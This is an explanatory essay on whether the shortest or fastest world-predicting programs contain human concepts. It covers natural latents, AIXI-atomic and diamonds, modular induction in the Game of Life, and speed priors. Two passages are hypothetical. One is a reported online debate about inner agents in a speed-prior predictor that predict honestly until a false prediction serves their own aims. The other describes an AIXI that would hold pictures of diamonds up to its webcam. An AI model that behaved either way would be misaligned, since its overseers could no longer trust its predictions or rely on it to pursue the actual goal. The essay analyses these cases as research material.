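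Something like this seems to happen when children learn to talk. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word. A few examples could supply 20 bits of information about which meaning is right, but hardly 20,000.

The saving depends on the list being reasonably short. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a detailed review of Wentworth's work, illustrates the difficulty with a rotating gear. One can track the gear's speed, its temperature, or any weighted sum of the two. If these sums counted as abstractions, and each of the two weights took 10 bits to specify, this one pair of quantities would add about a million entries to the list. Wentworth claims that the abstractions most minds use form a roughly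 discrete set that excludes such sums, but Chan and colleagues found no theorem that supports this.

### Trees in programs that are nearly the shortest

In a comment that Chan and colleagues quote, Wentworth also describes latent variables in terms of program length. He imagines somebody who can observe the entire low-level state of the universe and looks for the shortest program that outputs it. The latent variables are then the internal variables of the programs that compress this state almost as much as possible. This seems to conflict with the argument, since the variables of a physics program are fields or particles.

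The conflict is smaller than it looks if the laws are random. Let s be the state of the forest and T a map of its trees, which s determines. Then

−log₂ P(s) = −log₂ P(T) − log₂ P(s | T).

A program can therefore choose a map of the trees first and then fill in the molecules without adding to the noise term, provided it takes both probabilities from the same physics. The program needs the locator to calculate those probabilities, so it is longer than the plain physics program by about the locator's length.

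Describing a single cubic centimetre of a forest's air takes about 10²¹ bits, so an extra 20,000 bits is a negligible fraction of the total. A program with trees as parts can therefore compress the data almost as much as possible. But under the universal prior, those 20,000 bits reduce the program's weight by a factor of 2^20,000. So trees can be latent variables in Wentworth's sense and still be missing from the shortest program.

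### What two different models must share

The theorem in *Natural Latents* concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the world but may explain it with different hidden variables. It gives the conditions under which Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, for instance two separate chunks of a gas. The agents agree on how to divide the world into these parts and assign the same probabilities to everything that might be observed in them. A hidden variable Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once Λ is known:

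P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice's variable and Bob's must both satisfy this, so each explains everything the two parts have in common. Λ is redundant if either part alone determines it. A variable that both mediates and is redundant is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent, at least approximately, because it can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and the details of two well-separated chunks are unrelated once it is known.

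The theorem says that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. Suppose X₁ consists of two coin flips, t and a, while X₂ consists of the same flip t and another flip b. The parts share only t, so t is a natural latent. Bob might use t, the pair (t, a), or all three flips, each of which mediates and contains t. If Alice used (t, a) instead and Bob used (t, b), both variables would still mediate, but Bob's would not determine hers. The general proof is similar. Bob's variable mediates between the two parts, so it must contain whatever both parts reveal. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice's must be a function of each.

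The result also holds approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same median (whichever of heads or tails came up more often). On average, somebody who has seen only the second batch lacks 0.058 bits of information about the first batch's median. The theorem then guarantees that somebody who knows the bias lacks at most about 0.12 bits.

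Now let Alice be a person who thinks in terms of temperature, and let Bob's variable be the complete microscopic state in a physics program. The theorem implies that the physics program's states determine the temperature. That was never in doubt for a complete state, so the theorem is more informative about incomplete models. If the shortest program, whatever it is, makes the same predictions as Alice about two parts of the world, and its variables explain everything those parts share, then it contains every natural latent over them.

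This shows that the information is present, but not that it is represented or that it has a short locator. If one variable is a function of another, then some table gives the value of the first for each value of the second. A table for 300-bit states can have 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chan and colleagues had already made a related objection to Wentworth's earlier results. If a scrambling function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, the scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can get it out. The difficulty in this example is running time, because a short program could try every possible original. Tables with no short description are also a problem for program length.

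### Choosing the two parts

The theorem also has a more favourable use. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so "the natural latent over X₁ and X₂" picks out a single variable, up to a change of names. In the exact case, a short procedure can compute this variable from the physics program by grouping all states of X₁ that give the same forecast for X₂. (Shalizi and Moore group past observations in the same way to define their causal states.) The locator then needs this procedure and a specification of the two parts, which together might take a few thousand bits.

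This looks promising for temperature, since two sets of coordinates are enough to specify the parts to compare. It is close to circular for trees, because the obvious parts to compare are two trees, and specifying them as trees already takes a tree locator. Coordinates could pick out two regions that happen to contain oaks, but the regions also share the season, the weather and the composition of the air, and a natural latent would have to include all of these. Chan and colleagues note in their review of Wentworth's earlier results that the mathematics defines all the redundant information at once and provides no way to divide it into separate concepts.

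Chan and colleagues' most damaging example concerns the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are either both near +10 metres or both near −10, each with its own small random error from the same bell-shaped distribution. Either position is enough to determine the sign, so the sign is redundant information. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The sign can be determined from the centre of mass but not from the distance, so in these variables the redundant information has disappeared, although the physical situation is the same. Chan and colleagues doubt that there is always one right choice of variables, and say that there is no theory yet for finding it.

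The 2025 theorem deals with some of their other criticisms. Earlier results applied only at infinite distances, where even the gear's speed is lost in noise, while the new one covers finite parts and bounds the errors. But it assumes agreement on the two parts, and it doesn't prove that any learner will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent them. They also say that agents who want to communicate still have "the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents.

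### Does a program describe anything?

According to one objection from online discussions of Solomonoff induction, the question is meaningless because the shortest program describes neither physics nor people. A program is a list of operations on bits, and it isn't about electrons or people until somebody interprets it. The equation F = ma has the same form as P = IV, which gives electrical power as current times voltage. Students learn from a teacher, not from the equations, that the first is about force and the second about electricity. Similarly, naming a variable MASS doesn't change what a program does.

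The objection is right about the symbols, but the locator question doesn't depend on what they mean. Let T be a string of human-written labels recording whether a tree is in view in each frame of the video. T and the program with its record of random events are both strings, so K(T | program) is a definite number once the reference machine is fixed. People have to decide what counts as a tree when they write T, but nobody has to interpret the program.

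Comparing lengths shows whether the information about trees comes from the physics program or from the interpreter. Suppose T takes 200,000 bits to write down by itself and 20,000 with the help of the physics program. The physics program then supplies 180,000 bits of information about trees. A clever enough interpreter could find trees in anything, even the digits of π, but T still takes about 200,000 bits with the π program as input, because all the information about trees has to be in the interpreter.

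Applying the same test to the terms of physics gives the argument's conclusion a meaning that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the code. If a rule that finds electrons in the program's states takes 500 bits and a rule that finds people takes 50,000, the program is much closer to a description of physics than to a description of people. Rewriting the code in a scrambled form wouldn't change these numbers much as long as the new program prints the same simulated history, because one can run it and apply the old rules to the result.

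The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that the shortest program shows what the world is made of. Programs that simulate different worlds can print the same sensor stream, just as hypothesis A and the repaired hypothesis B described different grids but predicted the same patches for Cai.

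## Diamonds, chemistry and the Game of Life as tests of readable programs

Finding trees or people in a physics program requires a locator, and nobody knows how long one would be. One way to avoid this problem might be to restrict the hypotheses in advance, so that the shortest program left uses terms people already understand.

The usual test case is diamond, which is much easier to define than a tree. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an undated page on a reference site about mathematics and AI safety, measures the amount of diamond in the universe by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The challenge is to specify an agent with unlimited computing power that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. An unmodified AIXI can't be given this goal, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict the bits from a webcam,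 and only their output has a known meaning. If it were told to seek pictures of diamonds, it would hold pictures in front of its webcam instead of making diamonds.

### Worlds made only of classical atoms

In AIXI-atomic, a hypothetical variant of AIXI from Arbital, every hypothesis is a world of classical atoms, as a chemist who knew nothing of nuclear physics might describe it. Each atom is a token with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bound to. A short routine can measure the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. The routine works on every hypothesis because they all use the same format.

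Arbital makes some generous assumptions. It allows the atomic laws to contain ad hoc patches for whatever the programmers have already observed, because classical physics wrongly predicts that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. The agent also receives a ready-made bridge rule, a simple function that turns simulated photons striking the webcam into bits.

A problem arises when the webcam films something the patches don't cover, such as a new experiment in nuclear physics. A quantum hypothesis would predict the result, but AIXI-atomic doesn't have one. An ordinary atomic world predicts the wrong result and needs extra bits in its noise term. Another atomic world contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. This world obeys the atomic laws exactly and predicts the experiment as well as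 quantum physics does. Describing the computer takes a fixed number of bits, while the ordinary world's noise term grows with every experiment, so the world with the computer eventually becomes the simplest atomic explanation.

The theorem about changing reference machines leads to the same result. If one can build any computer out of classical atoms, then an atomic world is itself a universal machine, and the starting arrangement of its atoms is the program. Restricting the hypotheses to atomic worlds therefore amounts to changing the reference machine. This lengthens the best hypothesis by at most a constant, roughly the length of the computer's description.

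The definition of diamond now wrongly excludes Earth's diamonds, because they are patterns in the computer's memory, and counts the carbon outside the simulation instead. AIXI-atomic would try to increase the amount of diamond there, and Arbital says it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave.

An agent that rules out worlds made of quarks acts exactly like one that believes in them but values them all equally. Suppose the second agent gives quark worlds 99.99% of the probability and scores each of them 7 whatever it does. Those worlds add the same amount to every action's expected score, so the remaining 0.01% determines which action is best.

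The natural repair is to redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons. People make such adjustments fairly easily, but according to Arbital there is no known general rule for making them. Someone also has to decide whether diamond made from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as diamond, a question that couldn't arise under the old definition. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once people are described by their brain regions and mental abilities. A definition of "person" would meet many more borderline cases than a definition of diamond, so a scheme that worked for diamond might still fail for people.

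A commenter on the page objects that the problem arises only from the choice of example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world. The commenter considers that approach a dead end anyway, and would have the agent learn what a word refers to from its perceptions, then use the same method again when its model of physics changes. The objection seems right as a criticism of AIXI-atomic, but the proposed method replaces the definition with something like labelled examples, and the wrong locator can also fit those labels.

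### A computer inside a chemistry simulator

Physics has improved since the classical atom, so one could try the same approach with better laws. In one proposal from online discussions, the laws are fixed quantum-chemistry software that calculates how electrons and nuclei form and break bonds. The predictor searches only for a starting state and a bridge rule that stays the same at every time step. People wrote the software, so they know what its states mean and could look for diamonds in them.

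The person who proposed this wanted to show how it fails. A chemistry simulator can almost certainly imitate any computer (up to the limits of its memory), so the search may select a starting state that contains one. The bridge rule would then read its predictions from the computer's output. The computer could approximate quantum field theory better than the simulator does, with more detail where it matters, and so predict the camera's data more efficiently and probably more accurately.

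Under the universal prior, efficiency doesn't count, so the computer has to earn its place in bits. The hypothesis with the computer is shorter if and only if

C + P + R < S + B + E.

On the left, C is the length of the computer's description in terms of atoms, P is the program it runs, and R is the rule for reading its output. On the right, S is the intended starting state, B is its bridge rule, and E is the number of bits needed to correct the simulator's errors. Events that neither hypothesis can predict cancel out.

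Nobody has designed such a computer, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the processor has 20,000 atoms, and each takes 40 bits to specify its element and position, for a total of 800,000 bits. One memory cell of 1,000 atoms takes another 40,000. A short loop can repeat the cell as often as necessary, and making the memory a billion times larger adds only about 30 bits, so the computer can be gigantic without needing a much longer description. It can also be slow, because it could compute the footage long before the recording starts and play it back on time.

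The estimate for the program uses Hutter's larger figure of 160,000 bits for the laws and 20,000 for decoding the simulated camera. Another 20,000 for reading the output brings the left side to 1.04 million bits.

The right side depends on what the camera films. Suppose it films a woodland. The chemistry software leaves out gravity, so nothing in its simulation falls to the ground. It also can't start from the simple early universe, because without gravity no stars or planets would form. It has to start with the woods already in place, which takes a recipe that makes arrangements of atoms such as bark, leaves and faces likely. That recipe could easily take millions of bits. But even if it took none, and the software's errors needed only one bit of correction per thousand on a stream of a million bits a second, the computer would make up for its extra length in 17 minutes.

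Now suppose the camera watches a chemical reaction in a sealed flask, and the software predicts everything about the flask that can be predicted. A starting state of 5,000 bits and a bridge rule of 20,000 bits are enough. Adding the computer would make the total about a million bits longer and save nothing. It would also waste bits in the woodland case if the fixed laws were the true laws of physics and the program could start from the early universe, because the computer would be running laws that the world around it already follows.

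So the argument succeeds for the woodland but not in general, because being able to build a computer in the starting state doesn't mean that the shortest hypothesis will contain one. Far more combinations of starting state and bridge rule fail to use the software as intended than succeed, but that isn't a reason to expect the failure, since hypotheses matter by their prior weight, not their number. All the hypotheses that use a given computer have a combined weight of only about 2^(−C) times M(x), however many programs the computer can run.

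Another, simpler way to misuse the simulator requires no hardware. The starting state is a single atom drifting through empty space. The bridge rule reads the time from the atom's position, runs the full physics program up to that time and prints the right frame. The same rule applies at every step, as the proposal requires.

| Hypothesis for the woodland video | Starting state (bits) | Programs and bridge rule (bits) | Total (bits) |
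|---|---|---|---|
| Woods simulated as intended | 10,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,020,000, plus corrections |
| Computer in the starting state | 840,000 | 200,000 | 1,040,000 |
| Drifting atom and a long bridge rule | 1,000 | 180,000 | 181,000 |

Banning computers from the starting state would therefore not be enough. If the designer limited the bridge rule to 20,000 bits instead, the drifting atom would no longer work, but the computer would again be the best option.

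A restriction is more reliable when the unwanted solution can't be expressed. A convolutional layer in a neural network, for instance, applies the same filter everywhere in a picture, so it can't learn one filter for the left side and another for the right. That kind of restriction is hard to combine with a predictor that can model any computable world. The compromise hoped for in Arbital is a language that can describe every computable stream but in which not every program counts as an explanation. The simplest good hypothesis in this language would list diamond as, say, category 803,844, so the locator for diamond would do little more than point to that category. Arbital gives networks of causes and effects as an unrealistic example of such a language, and warns that the simplest network might still be one that simulates some other program.

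### Still lifes and prototypes

Kehrenberg (2025) looked for a language of this kind in *An introduction to modular induction and some attempts to solve it*. "Modular induction" is a search for the shortest world description built from separate parts that match human concepts and combine into larger ones. To make the problem easier, Kehrenberg considered unchanging worlds in which everything is visible.

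The first test world is the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns, called still lifes, never change. One is the beehive, a ring of six live cells around two dead ones.

Kehrenberg's file format stores each repeated pattern once, as a prototype, and replaces every copy with a pointer. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, a position takes 20 bits. A beehive fits in a box of four cells by three. Storing one without a prototype takes 20 bits for its position, perhaps 8 for the size of the box and 12 for the cells, for a total of 40. A prototype takes 20 bits for the size and the cells, and each pointer takes 24 (20 for the position and 4 for the prototype's label). The prototype saves space once there are two beehives,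 and with 500 the total is 12,020 bits instead of 20,000.

Prototypes can contain pointers to simpler prototypes. The prototype for the beehive with tail, a larger still life, can point to the beehive and add the cells of the tail. The top-level prototype describes the whole grid and occurs once. A computer could in principle try every possible file for a finite grid and keep the smallest. That file would list beehives as a separate part, so anyone could find them without a locator.

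However, the format only recognises exact copies, so it treats the four ways of attaching the tail to a beehive as four unrelated patterns. It would do even worse with oak trees, because two oaks contain many of the same molecules but no arrangement of atoms the size of an oak ever occurs twice.

### Why one program for everything wins

To allow for inexact copies, Kehrenberg measures similarity by conditional Kolmogorov complexity. For a prototype P with instances I₁, I₂ and so on, the cost of the concept is

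K(P) + Σ [K(Iᵢ|P) + cᵢ],

where cᵢ covers details such as the instance's position. An oak prototype would contain what oaks have in common, and each tree would add its own peculiarities. The best description of the world is the set of prototypes and instances with the lowest total cost.

This doesn't work, because

K(P, I₁, I₂, …) ≤ K(P) + Σ K(Iᵢ|P), up to small terms.

This holds because we can join the shortest program that prints P to the shortest programs that turn P into each instance, adding a few instructions that run the first program, keep its output and pass it to the others. The combined program prints the prototype and all the instances, and its length is the right-hand side plus the length of the joining instructions. The shortest program that prints them all can't be longer.

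It can be much shorter when concepts overlap, as in Hutter's case for unified theories, because a single program needs only one description of the plant cells that oaks and moss share. Adding mushrooms and squirrels saves more, and nothing stops the merging until a single prototype covers the entire world. That world then has one instance, itself, at a cost of

K(world) + K(world|world) + c ≈ K(world).

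The beehive format avoids this problem only because its prototypes must be stored cell by cell or built from pointers, so using the whole grid as a prototype doesn't make the description any shorter.

After several failed repairs, Kehrenberg replaced prototypes with generating functions. A generating function for oak leaves produces an average leaf given no input, and stranger leaves given longer inputs. This makes concepts more focused. A botanical textbook about apples is close to an apple as measured by K(I|P), because each contains information about the other, but a function that generates both would need extra code for paper and ink.

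Each function must be shorter than a limit θ, but it may call simpler functions, whose code does not count toward its length. The description of an aeroplane might call functions for wings and engines, much as people understand flight through ideas such as lift instead of the airflow around every part. The limit is meant to prevent any one function from describing everything.

It doesn't, because one of the functions can be an interpreter for a programming language. The inputs have no length limit, so the interpreter can take the shortest program for the whole world as its input. If that program is K(world) bits long and the interpreter takes u bits, the total is about K(world) + u. A hierarchy of meaningful concepts is also a program that prints the world, so it can't be much shorter than K(world), and to be shorter than the interpreter version it has to come within about u bits of K(world).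 If u is 2,000, a few duplicated routines would be enough to make the hierarchy longer.

Limiting the inputs would rule out worlds that contain a complicated component with no simpler parts. Lowering θ might rule out an interpreter in a single function, but several small functions could together form one. Universal computation takes very little code, since the table for rule 110 is eight bits long. Kehrenberg had no method for choosing θ and concluded that it was probably time to abandon this approach. Discarding uninteresting detail might work better than compressing the whole world, and is closer to what a natural abstraction does.

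### Would an efficient program reuse its parts?

The inequality compares separate programs with a single program, but doesn't show how the single program works inside. One reply to Kehrenberg is that an efficient program would have modules anyway, because it can save bits by describing a recurring pattern once and calling that code whenever it's needed. Supporters of this reply point to sparse autoencoders, which search trained neural networks for parts that match concepts.

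A subroutine of r bits that saves g bits on each of n uses shortens the program if n·g is greater than r. A subroutine for oaks could easily meet this condition in a description of a motionless forest. If it took 50,000 bits and saved 1,000 bits on each of 10,000 oaks, the program would be almost 10 million bits shorter. So the reply is plausible for the static worlds that Kehrenberg considered.

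A physics program instead produces oaks by simulating acorns, soil and sunlight. The code it reuses is the rule that updates the fields or particles. An oak subroutine wouldn't make the program shorter, because the laws already account for everything the trees have in common.

The Game of Life shows that this can happen even when the start is random. The rule takes 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. Suppose we fill a 1,024 by 1,024 grid by tossing a fair coin for each cell, run the rule until nothing changes, and are left with 6,000 still lifes. Specifying the exact start takes more than a million bits, while pointers to prototypes take only 144,000 bits, plus the bits for the prototypes themselves, so the description using prototypes seems much shorter.

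But the program doesn't have to specify the exact starting grid. Many starting grids lead to the same final grid, and the program can average over them, as the molecular model of a gas does. Its noise term is then −log₂ P(final grid), and no file format can use fewer bits on average for grids produced this way, which is a standard result in information theory. The rule and its loop add perhaps a few hundred bits. The shortest description may therefore contain no reference to beehives, even though they are all over the grid.

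The shortest program will have subroutines that match human concepts only if those concepts save bits that the laws don't already save. Repetition in the data isn't enough by itself, but concepts can save extra bits if the program is a coarse-grained model, or if the data show objects but nothing about how they came to exist.

### What do the well-fitting programs have in common?

Another reply is to look for the concept across many well-fitting programs instead of in a single one. A predictor that knows what a strawberry is should still know after it learns quantum field theory, so "strawberry" should be information that those programs share, however each represents it.

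*Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov* starts from a similar question about why people treat strawberries and chairs as things, but not half a strawberry combined with half a table. An answer can't begin with a list of variables, because the list is what needs explaining, but we can often compare several agents with different models of the world.

This requires deciding which programs to compare. Suppose the shortest program for a video is a physics program of 180,000 bits, and the best model in terms of objects takes 7 million. If the comparison includes only programs within 1,000 bits of the shortest, most of them will be slight variations on the same physics. They will share all of it, including quarks, and nothing will single out the strawberry. A margin of 10 million bits is wide enough to include the object model. But if the video is ten seconds long at a million bits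 a second, that margin also includes a program that simply stores the recording, so the footage is the only thing all the programs are sure to share.

The useful comparison is between programs that differ in how they treat quarks but are good enough to keep track of strawberries. The universal prior won't select such programs for us, because it gives the object model only about 2^(−6,820,000) times the weight of the physics program. Even with a good selection, we would still have to divide the information the programs share into separate concepts, which Chan and colleagues found no general way to do.

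The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead looks for common causes within a single model. In its *Finding gliders in the game of life*, scientists see only two cells of a Game of Life grid, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is alive on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would be alive exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this happen on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They suspect that something travels from A to B, and call it a glider.

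Their predictive model fills a grid at random, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the two cells' readings. One finds the glider by looking for an explanation of why the model reproduces the correlation. Treating every cell as independent doesn't explain it. A successful explanation starts with a glider, a particular pattern of five live cells that shifts one cell diagonally every four steps and so covers the distance in 100 steps. The pattern appears by chance at a rate of about 0.004%, which is the right order of magnitude. One can then test whether a new pair of readings came from a glider by checking whether the steps of this explanation took place.

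ARC intends the same method to work for a strawberry in a model based on quantum field theory, where the correlated readings would be the red colour, the seeds, the stem and the flavour. The method needs a precise definition of an explanation, and ARC hasn't settled on one that covers the general case. The method also has trouble with unusual causes, such as glider guns, which are patterns that emit one glider after another. In the explanation above, gliders form by chance at the start, so a detector based on it would probably reject a gun's gliders. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever produced it, but isn't sure this will work. If it does, strawberries would still be implicit in the physics program, but their locator could be short, because it would consist of a general search procedure and a list of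 the readings to explain.

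## A predictor charged for running time

The universal prior ignores running time, which greatly helps physics, whose laws are short but take an enormous amount of computation to run. A model in terms of trees and neighbours avoids nearly all of that computation. If the prior penalised slow programs, such a model might get more weight than physics, depending on how quickly the penalty grows with running time.

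### One bit for each doubling

The computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced a measure of complexity, called Kt, that adds a charge for time to program length:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t(p, x) }.

The minimum is over all programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. A program of 1,000 bits that runs for a million steps scores about 1,020. If it took two million steps, it would score 1,021.

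One bit of program length counts the same as one doubling of running time because of how long it takes to search for missing bits. Somebody who has lost the last ten bits of a program can recover them by trying all 1,024 endings, which takes about 1,024 times as long as running the right one, or ten doublings. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a search that weighs length and time this way. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i − length) steps, so each extra bit halves the steps a program gets. A program that prints x does so in phase i exactly when its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is at most i.

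Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, built a prior on the same idea because the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) explains that he was motivated by the assumption that a machine with limited resources computes our universe deterministically. He therefore requires that all the data no method can compute within t steps have a combined probability of at most a constant divided by t. Doubling t halves this limit, which is again a difference of one bit.

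He defines the prior by a game with a fair coin. The reference machine runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin toss as the machine needs them, and each new bit halves the machine's time allowance. Whenever the allowance runs out, the coin is tossed again. Heads doubles the allowance and tails ends the run. Each program bit therefore multiplies the program's weight by one quarter, and each doubling of time multiplies it by one half. Filan and colleagues show that a program's weight in this prior is 2^(−2·length)/t, up to a constant factor. They propose a variant with weight 2^(−length)/t, which matches Kt. The speed prior penalizes length more, relative to time, than the variant does.

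### What it costs to run the universe

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates how many elementary operations the observable universe can have performed since the big bang. His starting point is a theorem of quantum mechanics that limits how fast anything can change from one distinguishable state to another. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Multiplying the energy of all the matter within the horizon by the age of the universe t gives roughly

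operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120,

where ρ is the density of matter and c is the speed of light. The matter can hold about 10^90 bits. For comparison, Lloyd puts the total for all the computers people had built by about 2001 at no more than around 2 × 10^31 operations.

If each operation counts as one step, the charge for a physics program is log₂ 10^120, or about 399 bits. If the human-level model takes 10^20 steps, or about three million for every bit of a year's video at a million bits a second, its charge is about 66 bits. Under Kt, the physics program therefore stays ahead only if its length and noise together take over 332 fewer bits than the human-level model's. In Schmidhuber's version a lead of 166 bits is enough, because each bit of length counts double.

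A short sentence takes more than 332 bits to store, and Hutter's larger figure for the laws is nearly 500 times that number. A difference of 332 bits would not change the rankings in the invented examples from earlier sections, where physics was ahead by millions of bits or behind by more than a million. If physics saves one bit in every thousand on a stream of a million bits a second, the savings make up for the 332 bits in a third of a second.

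The result doesn't depend much on the estimate, either. If a simulation needed a billion times more operations than Lloyd's count, the charge would rise by 30 bits. A less efficient reference machine might square the running time, which would raise the charge to 797 bits.

In principle, running time still determines which program wins on a long enough stream. Filan and colleagues prove that if one program prints an endless stream, the combined share of all programs whose running times grow faster than its own shrinks to zero. Lloyd's count grows as the square of the universe's age, while the human-level model's running time might grow only in proportion to the length of the video. If both printed the same stream, the physics program would lose one more bit relative to the human-level model each time the age doubled. But removing a lead of 1,000 bits would take 1,000 doublings.

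### When simulation takes exponential time

Lloyd's count is the minimum that a simulation would need on a quantum computer, whose memory is a quantum system, but the universal prior's reference machine is an ordinary Turing machine. Describing the joint quantum state of n two-level particles generally takes 2^n numbers, so a straightforward simulation on an ordinary machine takes at least 2^n steps. Nobody has found a general method that avoids this exponential growth, or proved that none exists.

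If the running time is 2^n, its logarithm is n, and the charge is one bit for every particle simulated.

| Particles simulated exactly | Charge (bits) | Video of the same size, at a million bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 6.8 million | 6.8 million | 7 seconds |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁹ (the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air) | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | about 800,000 years |
| 10^90 | 10^90 | about 3 × 10^76 years |

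The running-time penalty in the second row cancels the lead that a 180,000-bit physics program had over a 7-million-bit object model. With one such particle per atom, that row corresponds to a cube of matter less than 200 atoms wide. For anything the size of a woodland, even a program that stored the footage bit by bit would score far better than an exact simulation.

The logarithmic charge can rank a human-level model above exact quantum physics, but only on a classical reference machine. On a quantum one, the charge drops to about 399 bits. The choice of machine matters much more once running time counts, because the difference between the two kinds can then grow with the size of the system. With program length alone, switching machines changes the totals by at most a constant.

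Schmidhuber instead treats his prior as a real guide to which universe we live in. Under that prior, a universe that needs exponentially growing resources would be very improbable. He therefore predicts that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", and that the small program he suspects is behind quantum randomness is also fast. If he is right, an ordinary computer can run the true laws quickly, and the penalty for running time is small again. A large quantum computer that worked as designed would be strong evidence against his view.

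Schmidhuber's version of the prior also penalizes genuine randomness. If a fair coin toss leaves no trace in the footage, two programs fit the data, one for each outcome, and each is one bit longer than the laws alone. Under the universal prior, or the variant that matches Kt, each program has half the weight that the laws alone would have, so together they have all of it and the toss adds no penalty. In Schmidhuber's prior each has a quarter, so together they have only half. Every unseen chance event therefore adds a penalty of one bit, and a simulation that used a billion of them would be penalized by a billion bits. Filan and colleagues prove a good bound on the errors of their variant when the data are partly random, and they suspect that no such bound holds for the original.

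### A short program that works out a fast one

A predictor doesn't have to simulate physics exactly. Engineers predict how a bridge will sway without solving equations for its electrons. The question is then how many bits a good approximation requires.

Christiano's worry about rival channels in a simulated universe also motivated an online discussion of the speed prior, in which one side argued as follows. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits and a usable fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger than n because the approximation is full of special cases and rules of thumb. A program that states the approximation directly has a very low weight. But scientists who know the laws can work out the approximation by reasoning, so a program can do the same. That program contains the laws and a procedure for doing science, so its length is n plus a constant. It does the reasoning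 once and uses the result for every frame.

One participant inferred that programs of this kind would dominate the speed prior. They found this alarming because a program that reasons its way to good predictions may contain agents with their own aims, who could predict correctly until a false prediction suited them. Another participant replied that a plain search procedure could find the approximation, and that adding treachery would make the program longer. The first answered that brute-force search takes too long to keep any weight if the prior penalizes running time heavily, so the program needs an efficient way to search, such as an agent. The two did not settle whether a simple, efficient search without an agent exists.

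Whichever is right, the argument weakens the case for a human-level program. In an invented example, the laws take 160,000 bits, the reasoning procedure 1 million, and the object model 7 million. If the reasoning takes 10^40 steps, its running time adds only 133 bits, so the program that reasons from the laws totals about 1.16 million bits. This total is too low, because the program can't deduce historical accidents from the laws. If a fifth of the object model records such accidents, the program needs another 1.4 million bits for them, but it is still about 4.4 million bits shorter than the object model.

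This program's text need not mention trees, except where the accidents require it. But once the program has finished reasoning, its memory might well represent trees explicitly, since a fast model of a woodland probably has variables for them. A penalty on running time can therefore bring human-level concepts into the program as it runs, even when its shortest text starts from physics.

### A limit instead of a charge

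A logarithmic penalty on running time adds 399 bits for a program that takes 10^120 steps. A limit of 10^30 steps excludes that program, however much it saves in length or noise. The limit also excludes a program that works out its own approximation, if the reasoning alone takes 10^40 steps.

A predictor with a preset time limit may fail on a source that needs slightly more time. Filan and colleagues give the example of an earlier predictor by Vladimir Vovk, which runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data) but requires its designer to choose a time limit for its hypotheses in advance. The variant of the speed prior needs no such choice, and it makes only about log n errors in n predictions on any deterministic stream that a program can compute in polynomial time, up to a constant that depends on the stream. But nobody can compute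 the variant itself in polynomial time. The best known method takes doubly exponential time, and any predictor that somebody builds has a time limit even if its designer didn't choose one.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask what a predictor with a hard limit can learn. They consider only programs that can calculate the probability of any possible data set, and draw samples, within T steps. Among these, let P* be the program that minimises

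length(P) + the expected value of −log₂ P(X),

where X is the random data. This is the same total of length and noise as before, without the slow programs. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the expected noise is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a predictor with this budget can use, and the entropy measures what looks random to it.

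The requirement to calculate probabilities puts programs that simulate physics at a disadvantage. A program that contains the physical laws could simulate one possible history within the time limit but not average over all the histories that fit the footage. In the mixture over all programs, separate programs shared that averaging, whereas here a single program has to do all of it within the limit.

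A pseudorandom generator shows how much a limit on running time can matter. A secure generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, a predictor without a time limit needs only the generator and the seed. For a predictor limited to polynomial time, the string has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. If the randomness in physics came from such a generator, that fact would not improve the limited predictor's predictions.

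Other simple processes leave patterns that a limited predictor can use. In the Game of Life, a predictor with enough time can find the state of the grid after many steps by applying the rule repeatedly. A predictor with too little time for this does better by learning which objects occur, how fast gliders travel and what happens when objects collide. A catalogue of objects and collisions is much longer than the rule, so the limited predictor has the longer program, which must include objects that the shortest description could leave out. Finzi and colleagues expect the useful catalogue to keep growing with the size of the grid, but they haven't proved it.

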